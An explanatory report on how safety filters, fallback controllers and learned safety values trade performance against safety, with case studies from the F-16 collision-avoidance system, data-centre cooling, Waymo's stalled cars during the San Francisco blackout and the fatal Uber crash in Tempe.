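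A learned controller can also train while the fallback is in control, to become less likely to need it again. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, the neural controller keeps proposing actions during this time. The system simulates each proposal for one step, gives a large penalty to any that would lead outside the recoverable region, and trains the controller on the results.

Phan and colleagues ran the rover 10,000 times through a fixed field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 runs, for an average of 156 time steps (about 16 seconds). A typical run took about 139 steps, so a takeover could double the journey time. The fallback is slow because it stops the rover, then drives it in a random safe direction until the rover is at least 81 centimetres from every obstacle.

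The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 runs used to measure the effect of retraining. The neural controller ran without the fallback, and each run ended at the first unrecoverable action.

| Neural controller | Unrecoverable action | Out of time | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million more steps of ordinary training instead | 78 | 43 | 879 |

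Retraining worked much better than a far larger amount of ordinary training. Phan and colleagues explain that retraining concentrates on states near the switching boundary, while ordinary training starts from random places. Since the obstacles never moved, the rover may have gained less general skill than the table suggests.

In their tests on an artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's insulin, the return rose from 824 to 2,402 after retraining, and unrecoverable actions fell from one in every run to none. Most of the increase in return came from longer runs, which averaged 500 steps after retraining, compared with 217 before. The return per step rose from 3.8 to 4.8, or about 26%. The researchers had also deliberately undertrained the first controller.

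Phan and colleagues also trained pendulum controllers behind a filter in two ways. Controllers trained on the fallback's replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average. Controllers trained on their own rejected actions, with a penalty, never proposed one. This fits the earlier evidence for penalising unsafe proposals. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless favours retraining on the fallback's actions, because this requires no simulation and so takes less computation.

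### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows what happens when a filter interferes too often. It guards a human pilot, so it provides no evidence about learning.

*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes a system that compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to Air Force Materiel Command, pilots flew 87 controllable F-16s into the ground between 1979 and the end of the system's development, killing 69 people. The system was meant to reduce such accidents by 98%.

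The NASA briefing *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) ranks preventing collisions third among the design criteria, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot's mission.

The reason for this order is that pilots can switch the system off. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, report that pilots quickly learned to ignore earlier warning systems, or turned them off, because of false warnings. If a system prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but pilots turn it off for a fifth of their flying, it prevents only about 78% overall. A less cautious system that prevented 90% and that pilots always left on would save more aircraft. Too large a margin can therefore reduce safety as well as performance when a human can turn the system off.

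Auto GCAS avoids nuisance activations by waiting until the last moment. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery, including the response delay, the roll to level wings and a pull-up at 5 g. It intervenes only when this path comes too close to the ground. Acting so late requires an accurate prediction, so the test team measured how much error came from navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot.

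Skoog measures the margin in time rather than distance. The *available reaction time* is how much longer the recovery could be delayed and still work. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft loses about 65 metres of height in 1.5 seconds in a 10-degree dive and 325 metres in a 60-degree dive, so a fixed height limit suited to the steep dive would constantly interfere with low-level flying. Test runs began with at least 4 seconds of reaction time, and the team planned to reduce this in stages to no less than 1.5 seconds.

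A *nuisance activation* is one that the pilot considers unwarranted. When Huffman and colleagues wrote their paper, only one criterion existed for predicting which activations pilots would consider unwarranted. The later flight programme included a dedicated series of tests for nuisance activations, from structured manoeuvres to a more realistic assessment of normal flying. The last flight, described in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, included low-level flying among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check for them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a total of 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Pilots provoked many of these recoveries on purpose, so the totals show how thoroughly the team tested the system but don't give a nuisance rate.

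The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in autumn 2014. In May 2016 it saved a trainee who had lost consciousness under high g-forces, as Thuloweit recounts in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. SpaceDaily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* reports this as the fourth confirmed rescue, and there have been more since. Intervening when a pilot is unconscious doesn't reduce performance, because the pilot can no longer carry out the mission.

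### Cooling data centres within narrow limits

The 2018 blog post *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a learned system that Google and DeepMind gave direct control of cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, the system used neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best combination that satisfied the safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked the settings before applying them, and operators could take over at any time.

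Energy savings, compared with the period before AI control, rose from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months. A learner can therefore improve a great deal inside tight limits. The designers deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and they acknowledged that this sacrificed some savings for safety and reliability. They did not say how much, and the amount can't be worked out from the rise in savings.

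In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues reported savings of about 9% and 13% in later tests of the method at two other sites. The buildings, equipment and existing controllers all differed, so the smaller savings do not show that the safety limits reduced performance more there.

### A controller that decides when to act

Simulations can include the comparison that these industrial tests lacked. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose a motor command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save computing and communication, but an unstable machine can fall over before the next update. The assurance layer predicts the machine's state at the end of each interval. If the machine would tilt too far, a simple fallback controller takes over and updates at the shortest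 interval.

The researchers then trained and tested agents without the assurance layer or the penalty for triggering it. The table gives the average number of seconds between updates.

| Simulated machine | With assurance | Without assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 | 0.167 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 | 0.222 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 0.302 | 0.310 |

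On the first three machines, removing the assurance layer shortened the intervals by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. Without the layer, the planar quadrotor also strayed about three times as far from its target position. An assurance layer cannot raise the best possible performance, so the agents without it must have learned worse policies. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the layer's override let agents choose long intervals without guarding against failure.

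They removed the penalty along with the override, so this comparison alone cannot separate the two effects. In another test, they removed the override but kept a penalty, whose weight adjusted automatically. On the same three machines, intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than with the full method, and violation rates reached 35%, so the override itself probably helped.

The three-dimensional quadrotor gives weaker support. Removing the assurance layer left the quadrotor's intervals almost unchanged, although its tilt roughly doubled. An agent trained with only a penalty matched the assured agent and had no violations. The quadrotor was trained with SAC, while the main results for the other machines came from a deep Q-network, so the learning algorithm may explain part of the difference. The fallback's mathematical guarantee also did not hold for the quadrotor at the chosen update rate.

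Longer intervals also reduced precision. The pendulum's overall deviation from upright was about 22 times as large as with a conventional controller that updated every 0.05 seconds.

### A filter that guards a pilot against faulty automation

*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) simulates an F-16 in which automation adds its commands to the pilot's. To protect the pilot from the automation, a filter runs a model of how the pilot would fly alone and keeps the pilot's actual workload and the aircraft's motion close to that model. A safe command always exists because the filter can disconnect the automation.

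The table shows how much the error in following a target pitch angle changed relative to the pilot alone. The study involved no learning, and both the pilot and the aircraft were mathematical models.

| Automation | Error without filter | Error with filter | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Drifting | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Frozen | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
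| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

Under faults, the filter was active 67% to 100% of the time, yet the error stayed within 14% of the pilot's own. These frequent interventions reduced performance very little because the blocked commands were harmful. When the automation was healthy, the filter was active less often but reduced performance more, removing over half of the improvement in tracking. Some of this loss was intentional, since Uzun and Yildiz also wanted to keep the pilot busy enough to stay attentive.

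The filter would be hard to justify by average tracking error alone. Even if every fault were as bad as the amplified one, the automation would have to be faulty roughly 16% of the time for the filter not to increase average error. The filter is useful mainly because it prevents loss of control, which average error does not capture.

### What operators can measure

Laboratory studies can compare filtered agents with unfiltered ones, as Hamilton and colleagues did with simulated spacecraft docking. The operator of a real aircraft or cooling plant can count rescues and unwanted interventions and measure the energy saved, but usually cannot run the machine without protection to find out how much the protection reduces performance.

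Operators could estimate part of the performance lost to the filter by widening its limits in small steps and recording the change in performance at each one. They could also record the actions the filter rejects and simulate the results of allowing them. Neither method would show what a controller might have learned if it had been trained under looser limits from the start.

Tests on real machines can also reveal delays that go unnoticed in many simulators, which pause while the filter finishes its calculation. The crashes in *SOTER* showed up because its simulation ran the drone's software in real time. A designer can allow for such delays with faster computers or a larger safety margin, but the larger margin reduces performance on every flight.

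## What can driving data say about the cost of caution?

Self-driving car companies have to disclose more about how their machines behave than operators of cooling plants or fighter aircraft do. The best-known figure is miles driven per *disengagement*, which news reports often use to rank companies. We can learn very little from it about how much a safety filter reduces performance. Data on needless stops, hard braking and requests for human help would be more useful, but companies publish less of it.

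### Disengagements in California

Starting in 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles every year. A disengagement meant that the self-driving mode was switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

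The latest yearly figures cover December 2024 to November 2025. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) gives the total distance but no breakdown by company. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry, compiled the figures below from the DMV's data in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

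| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These miles probably all come from cars with a safety driver on board. The three companies' distances add up to 4.7 million miles, and the California State Assembly puts driverless testing at another 4.2 million. Together, these account for nearly all of the total. Commercial robotaxi trips are also missing, because companies did not have to report disengagements for cars under a deployment permit.

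Zoox's rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 disengagements. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement.

### Why the rate does not measure a filter's cost

A disengagement occurs when a human overrides the whole self-driving system. A filter inside the software could reject the learned planner's proposals many times a mile without causing one. The filter could even lower the disengagement rate by making the car overly cautious, since a car that waits half a minute at every junction gives its safety driver little reason to take over.

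According to Robohub, companies typically tell safety drivers to take over if they have any doubts, but what counts as a doubt varies between drivers and companies.

Suppose two fleets use identical cars and software on the same streets. Each fleet meets 200 awkward situations per 100,000 miles, and its safety drivers can judge how likely the software is to make a dangerous mistake in each one. Cautious drivers in one fleet take over when the risk is above 1%, while relaxed drivers in the other wait until it is above 10%.

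| Risk of a mistake | Situations | Expected mistakes | Cautious drivers | Relaxed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 150 | 0.15 | Leave it | Leave it |
| 2% | 40 | 0.80 | Take over | Leave it |
| 20% | 10 | 2.00 | Take over | Take over |

The relaxed fleet's software is no better than the cautious fleet's, and its drivers let through about six times as many mistakes (0.95 rather than 0.15). Yet it looks five times as good when measured by disengagements, with 10, or one every 10,000 miles, compared with the cautious fleet's 50, or one every 2,000 miles.

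Neither figure measures lost performance. If each takeover delays the car by 20 seconds, the cautious fleet loses 17 minutes per 100,000 miles and the relaxed one loses about 3. Driving that far takes 5,000 hours at an average of 20 miles per hour, so both losses are negligible.

Differences in routes make comparisons even harder. Robohub points out that urban streets with pedestrians are much more difficult than highways, and that many teams do much of their testing outside California. Tesla, for example, reported no test miles in the state for the sixth year in a row (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*). The California DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

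A driverless car has nobody on board to take over. When it is unsure, it may stop, slow down or ask for remote advice, and these responses appear in different records or in none.

Most importantly, a disengagement report does not show what would have happened without the takeover. The car might have hit someone, or it might have continued safely and arrived ten seconds earlier. According to Robohub, Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, used to replay disengagements in a simulator to estimate what would have happened. The estimate depends on how the simulated pedestrians and drivers react.

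### What the new rules require

California dropped disengagement reports when it adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. The state's DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and did not provide meaningful insight into safety. The companies had argued for the change, which may well improve the safety data but also removes the only regular public record of precautionary takeovers.

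California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the new monthly reports for cars being tested:

- *System failures*, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- *Immobilizations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away.
- *Hard braking*, above a set threshold and on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.
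- *Miles driven* in self-driving mode.

Companies also have to report crashes in the federal format. Cars in commercial service must meet most of the same requirements, but the California State Assembly notes that the hard-braking reports apply only to testing. The four new monthly reports start 120 days after the rules take effect, which means late August 2026 at the earliest.

Immobilizations and hard braking come closer to measuring the effects of caution than disengagements did. But a company that suppresses hard braking to improve its figures could make its cars less safe, so a low hard-braking count is not necessarily a good sign.

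### Better measures of caution

Journey time is the most direct measure of lost performance, but the new monthly reports do not include it. A researcher could send a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi along the same route at the same time and compare how long they take. Some of the difference would be due to traffic rules, because the robotaxi obeys speed limits that the human driver ignores. The safety margin would account only for the time lost to unnecessary hesitation.

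Hard braking without a hazard hardly affects journey time. A braking event is reportable if a car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. If a car travelling at 35 miles per hour brakes just hard enough to qualify and then speeds up again at 1.5 metres per second squared, it loses about a quarter of a second. The larger harms are discomfort for the passengers and danger from the car behind.

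The company must report the type of object that triggered each braking event, and one option is "no recognized object". The share of events in this category will give a rough idea of how often cars brake for nothing. It will miss other false alarms, such as an emergency stop for a plastic bag that the software mistook for a solid obstacle. The speed-limit threshold also excludes many city streets.

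Needless braking can cause rear-end collisions. In 2023, US regulators opened an investigation into Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, after complaints that its cars braked inappropriately and other vehicles ran into them. The regulators closed the investigation in August 2024 after a software recall, according to the California State Assembly.

The same background paper cites a study that found that 58% of self-driving car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That share does not show that caution caused extra crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 30 rear-end crashes and 70 others on the same roads, while self-driving cars had 28 and 20. Rear-end collisions would then make up 58% of the self-driving cars' crashes, even though these cars had fewer crashes of both kinds.

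A crash rate per mile would be more informative, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains why rates are hard to obtain. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Even with that mileage, researchers have to correct for differences between what companies and human drivers report.

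Some safety guarantees also fail to rule out rear-end crashes caused by unnecessary braking. A filter designed to prevent only crashes for which its own car is to blame can brake for a shadow, cause the car behind to hit it, and still satisfy its specification.

Requests for remote help are another useful measure. A *remote assistant* gives a car advice or a new goal. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a car contacts these assistants automatically when it is unsure how to proceed, and that they do not take control of it. The number of requests per mile, the waiting time and the share of requests in which the human disagrees with the car would show how much this precaution delays traffic and how often it is useful. A power cut in San Francisco provided some of this data in unusual detail.

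### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. In some cases, though, a car also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, then waited for the reply. These waits caused many of the delays.

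Waymo's cars were able to cross dark junctions. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and the approach had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing to the state's utilities regulator. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo started returning cars to their depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above the usual level and the assistants took longer to respond. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to their depots.

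Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

These stops add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo says that not all of them happened at dark signals, since some were due to congestion or other drivers' behaviour, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. The time lost to the confirmation rule could therefore be less than 53 hours.

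The effect of such a rule depends heavily on how many cars request help at once. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute and reaches 150 cars after half an hour. A car joining it then waits seven and a half minutes.

Stopped cars can also lengthen the queue by blocking others. Stanford CIS describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and points out that treating each car as independent makes the gridlock harder to clear. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event was a failure of operational management rather than of the software in the cars. His view fits Waymo's timeline, in which the cars coped until the assistants could no longer keep up. But the software's default made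 the cars depend on quick answers from the assistants, so the two causes are hard to separate.

The delays affected more than Waymo's passengers. In its summary of a city hearing, the county transport authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 manual retrievals, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and cars in the way of firefighters responding to two fires. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing shows that this is the number of stops, not cars. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly.

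Earlier examples treated standing still as a safe fallback, which is reasonable for a robot in an empty room. But a car stopped in a junction may satisfy a rule against collisions while keeping an ambulance from reaching a patient. A more complete safety rule would count blocking an emergency route as a failure, so waiting indefinitely would no longer be a valid fallback.

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send to remote assistance. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region do not need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner.

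The first change reduces the margin only when the cars have extra information that makes it less necessary. This resembles the racing filter that adjusted its margin to suit its confidence, except that Waymo uses information about the whole region rather than the car's own sensors. The change's success depends on whether the cars judge dark junctions correctly by themselves. The share of requests in which assistants told a car not to go would be good evidence of whether they do, but Waymo's two accounts do not include it.

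California has also tightened its requirements. Companies must now answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials declare an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The new immobilization reports cover only cars that somebody had to retrieve or drive away, so they would include at most about 4% of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco. The utilities regulator collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally claims confidentiality for its figures and released the San Francisco figures voluntarily. At the city hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators the company has relative to the size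 of its fleet.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber had the opposite problem in 2018, when a delay meant to prevent needless braking also postponed the response to a real hazard. On the night of 18 March, one of its test cars, with a safety driver on board, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

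| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | Classified her as unknown and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40 | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and began to slow down |
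| 0 | 39 | Hit her |

The system detected Herzberg early enough to stop but did not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to work out her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber called the one-second delay *action suppression*. During this second, the system held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the safety driver took over first. Uber had introduced the delay because the system produced false alarms that could trigger extreme manoeuvres.

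After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. This was an odd choice, because even when hard braking can't prevent a collision, it can save a pedestrian's life by reducing the speed of impact.

The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. By a rough calculation, if it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the system's normal maximum, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 miles per hour rather than 39, unless she had moved clear in the extra time.

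But the system also let braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. With that limit in place, removing the delay would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour. Much of the harm from the delay therefore depended on Uber's other limits on braking, and by 1.2 seconds before impact the prediction errors had already used up most of the time available.

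Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers, among other factors. The delay relied on an attentive driver to act while the software waited, so neither protection worked when she looked away.

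Engineers have good reason to introduce such a delay when false alarms far outnumber real emergencies. Suppose a test car meets a real emergency every 50,000 miles but has a false alarm every 50 miles. Then 1,000 of every 1,001 emergency stops are needless, and each one could injure a passenger or cause a rear-end crash. But a delay applied to every alarm also delays braking in the real emergency.

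Nuisance activations were also a problem for the F-16's ground collision system, and its designers responded by making it wait. But that system calculates how long it can wait and still recover, whereas Uber's delay had a fixed length and began only after the system had recognised an emergency. A filter could keep a one-second delay without losing protection only if it included the delay in its stopping distance, which at 43 miles per hour means acting 19 metres earlier. It would then have to predict further ahead, which would probably produce more false alarms.

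After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed harder braking and kept Volvo's emergency braking active during automated driving. It also changed the software so that reclassifying an object no longer erased its past positions. This last change addresses the cause more directly, because better predictions can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards, while adjusting the alarm threshold alone reduces one by increasing the other.

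### Learned planners with a safety layer

Self-driving systems increasingly use learned planners, which makes a separate check on their decisions more important. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested such a check in *SafetyNet*. They trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a simple rule-based layer that checks each planned path for problems such as likely collisions or physically impossible movements. If a path fails, the layer substitutes one that passes.

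In simulation, the layer reduced the planner's collisions by 95%. It was not an absolute filter, since 5% of the collisions remained. The researchers then used the combined system to drive a real car in downtown San Francisco.

The fall in collisions does not show how much the layer reduced performance. Suppose the planner alone would have 100 collisions in a million plans. A layer that rejected 95 plans and one that rejected 50,000 could both prevent 95 collisions, but the second would interfere with one plan in twenty. Researchers would also need to know what replaced each rejected plan to judge the effect on journeys.

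*DriveIRL* (2022), from the self-driving company Motional, applied its check earlier. It generates varied possible paths, removes those that fail a simple safety filter, and has a learned model score the rest. This is a form of masking, so the filter never overrides the learned model's choice. The researchers drove a car with this system in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. However, the safety margin can still reduce performance, because the model can't choose a good path that the filter has removed.

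Commercial systems have adopted similar designs. In December 2025, Waymo described a learned model that generates paths for the car and a separate onboard layer that validates them. In January 2026, Nvidia presented a driving system for Mercedes-Benz cars that runs a learned planner alongside an older, conventional one. Nvidia's system is essentially a Simplex architecture, in which a safety evaluator checks whether the learned planner is reliable in the current situation and the conventional planner takes over if it is not.

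A capable fallback of this kind can greatly reduce how much interventions hurt driving performance. If the evaluator rejects a plan at a confusing junction, the conventional planner may still drive through it, whereas a simpler filter would stop the car in the road. Performance then drops only by the difference in how well the two planners drive. But the conventional planner is complicated software that can make mistakes, so switching to it does not provide the guarantee that a fully verified fallback would.

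## When do learned filters recover lost performance?

A learned filter gets its safe set, safety estimates or fallback controller at least partly from data. Learning can make a filter less restrictive by finding a larger safe set than engineers could calculate, replacing worst-case assumptions about wind or friction with measurements, or finding corrections that interfere less with the task. None of these can recover performance lost to the safety rule itself.

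### The safety Bellman equation

For machines too complex for exact reachability analysis, researchers train neural networks to estimate the safety value V described earlier. The networks learn from the *safety Bellman equation*. For a system without disturbances, *CrossSafe* (2026) writes it as

V(s) = min { g(s), max over actions of V(next state) },

where g(s) is again the distance from failure in state s. An ordinary value function adds up rewards over time, while this one keeps only the worst moment.

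Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a wall and can accelerate or brake. If it brakes, it stops 1.5 metres away and can stay there. If it accelerates, it is 1 metre away after one step but moving too fast to stop, and the next step takes it 1 metre past the wall's surface. The crash has a value of −1. The state just before it has a value of min{1, −1} = −1, even though the robot hasn't hit the wall yet. From the starting point, accelerating has a value of min{2, −1} = −1 and braking has a value of min{2, 1.5} = 1.5, so the filter blocks accelerating.

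This equation is hard to learn from because it can have many solutions. For the stopped robot it reads V = min{1.5, V}, which is true for V = 1.5 but also for 0.3 or −4. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With the signs used here, the version in *λ-Reachability* (2026) is

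V(s) = (1 − γ) × g(s) + γ × min { g(s), max over actions of V(next state) }.

With discounting, only V = 1.5 fits the stopped robot, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can estimate V from experience. But discounting also makes danger look smaller, as the example shows.

| γ | Value one step before the crash | Value of accelerating from 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | −1 | −1 |
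| 0.99 | −0.98 | −0.95 |
| 0.9 | −0.80 | −0.52 |
| 0.7 | −0.40 | 0.32 |

At γ = 0.7, the filter would let the robot accelerate into the wall. Discounting can only raise the value, because g(s) is never smaller than the minimum it is averaged with, so on its own it can make a filter accept dangerous actions but not refuse safe ones. The value approaches the exact one as γ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation designed to keep the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the right place.

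### Safety critics

A *safety critic* usually estimates the total future cost of an action, or the probability that it will lead to a failure. Researchers developed several versions in 2020 and 2021. Recovery RL pairs the critic with a second policy that takes over when the estimated risk is too high. Conservative safety critics overestimate the cost to compensate for dangers missing from the data.

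In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) compared several critics on six simulated tasks. They used the critics to train the policy under a limit on average cost, not to override its actions. Their own version adds the most caution where the critic's predicted cost is both high and uncertain. The table gives the average reward, then the average cost, for three of the tasks.

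| Task | No critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaching goals | 8.74 (5.36) | 7.54 (5.65) | 8.65 (5.28) | 8.84 (5.05) |
| Car pressing buttons | 7.51 (10.30) | 2.48 (4.04) | 6.45 (6.49) | 7.69 (6.32) |
| Running robot with a speed limit | 5.71 (21.82) | 3.19 (0.32) | 4.13 (2.71) | 3.76 (0.20) |

On the button task, the plain critic cut the cost by 61% but reduced the reward by two-thirds. The uncertainty-weighted critic cut the cost by 39% and kept all of the reward. On the goal task, the plain critic lowered the reward without making the car safer. Better estimates can recover some performance, but no method had an average cost of zero on any of the six tasks. A budget permits some cost, so these results are weak evidence of how a critic would perform under an absolute rule.

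### Recovering the margin but not the rule

A good test of a learned filter needs a task where the rule and the margin both reduce performance and the exact answer is known. The simplest task in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) meets these conditions. An agent accelerates back and forth along a line. It must stay between −1 and 1, but its reward is highest at −2 and 2, so the best safe behaviour is to wait right at the limit.

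FAITH learns a safety value with the discounted equation and trains a second network to make the smallest correction that is safe according to this value. The task policy learns with the filter on and receives only the task reward. The comparison agents used a simple barrier function built as if the machine could change speed instantly. The safety figures cover only starting states from which failure was avoidable.

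| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best safe controller | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% |
| Simple barrier, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Simple barrier, loose setting | −187.5 | 0% |

The cautious barrier's return was 22 points below the best safe controller's, and FAITH recovered all but about 1 of them. Almost all of the 22-point loss came from the margin, since an agent trained with the same learning algorithm and an exact filter also earned −219.4. The agent with the loose barrier earned 32 points more than any safe controller could, but it broke the rule in every run. Those 32 points are part of the return lost by obeying the rule, and FAITH recovered none of them.

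The same method worked on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, a system far too complex for exact calculation. The robot had to walk at a commanded velocity while keeping its whole body out of protected regions, such as the space around a person. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 trials of each controller.

| Controller | Return | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2,428 | 804 |
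| Simple barrier, α = 0.1 | 2,182 | 2 |
| Simple barrier, α = 1 | 2,362 | 12 |
| FAITH | 2,365 | 2 |

At the same level of safety, the simple barrier reduced the return by 10%, while FAITH reduced it by less than 3%. Loosening the barrier's rate setting α could have recovered nearly the same return, but with ten more violations. The comparison favours FAITH because its task policy trained with the filter, whereas the simple barrier corrected a policy trained without one. Some of the difference may therefore come from the mismatch between policy and filter instead of the margin.

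In a harder version, the robot was pushed at the start of each trial, and FAITH's return was much lower. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 22% of trials and earned a return of 123. The most cautious simple barrier kept it safe in 84.5% of trials with a return of 115, and FAITH kept it safe in 85.5% with a return of only 80. FAITH had learned to make the robot give up its balance and fall away from the protected region, which satisfies a rule that protects people but not the robot. It avoided a violation in 38 more trials than the barrier did, but its return was 31% lower. That may be the right choice when a person can be hurt, but FAITH did not recover any performance here.

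### Replacing worst-case assumptions with measurements

Suppose a designer knows only that a car's brakes can slow it by at least 4 metres per second squared. To stop the car from 10 metres per second, a safety filter must then allow 12.5 metres. If measurements put the braking strength at 7, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a filter that subtracts three standard deviations would assume 6.4 and allow 7.8 metres. If the true strength is 7, the car stops in 7.1 metres, so the measurements cut the excess distance from 5.4 metres to 0.7. The designer can no longer be certain that the car will stop in the distance allowed, because there is about a 0.1% chance that the brakes are weaker than the filter assumes, if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution.

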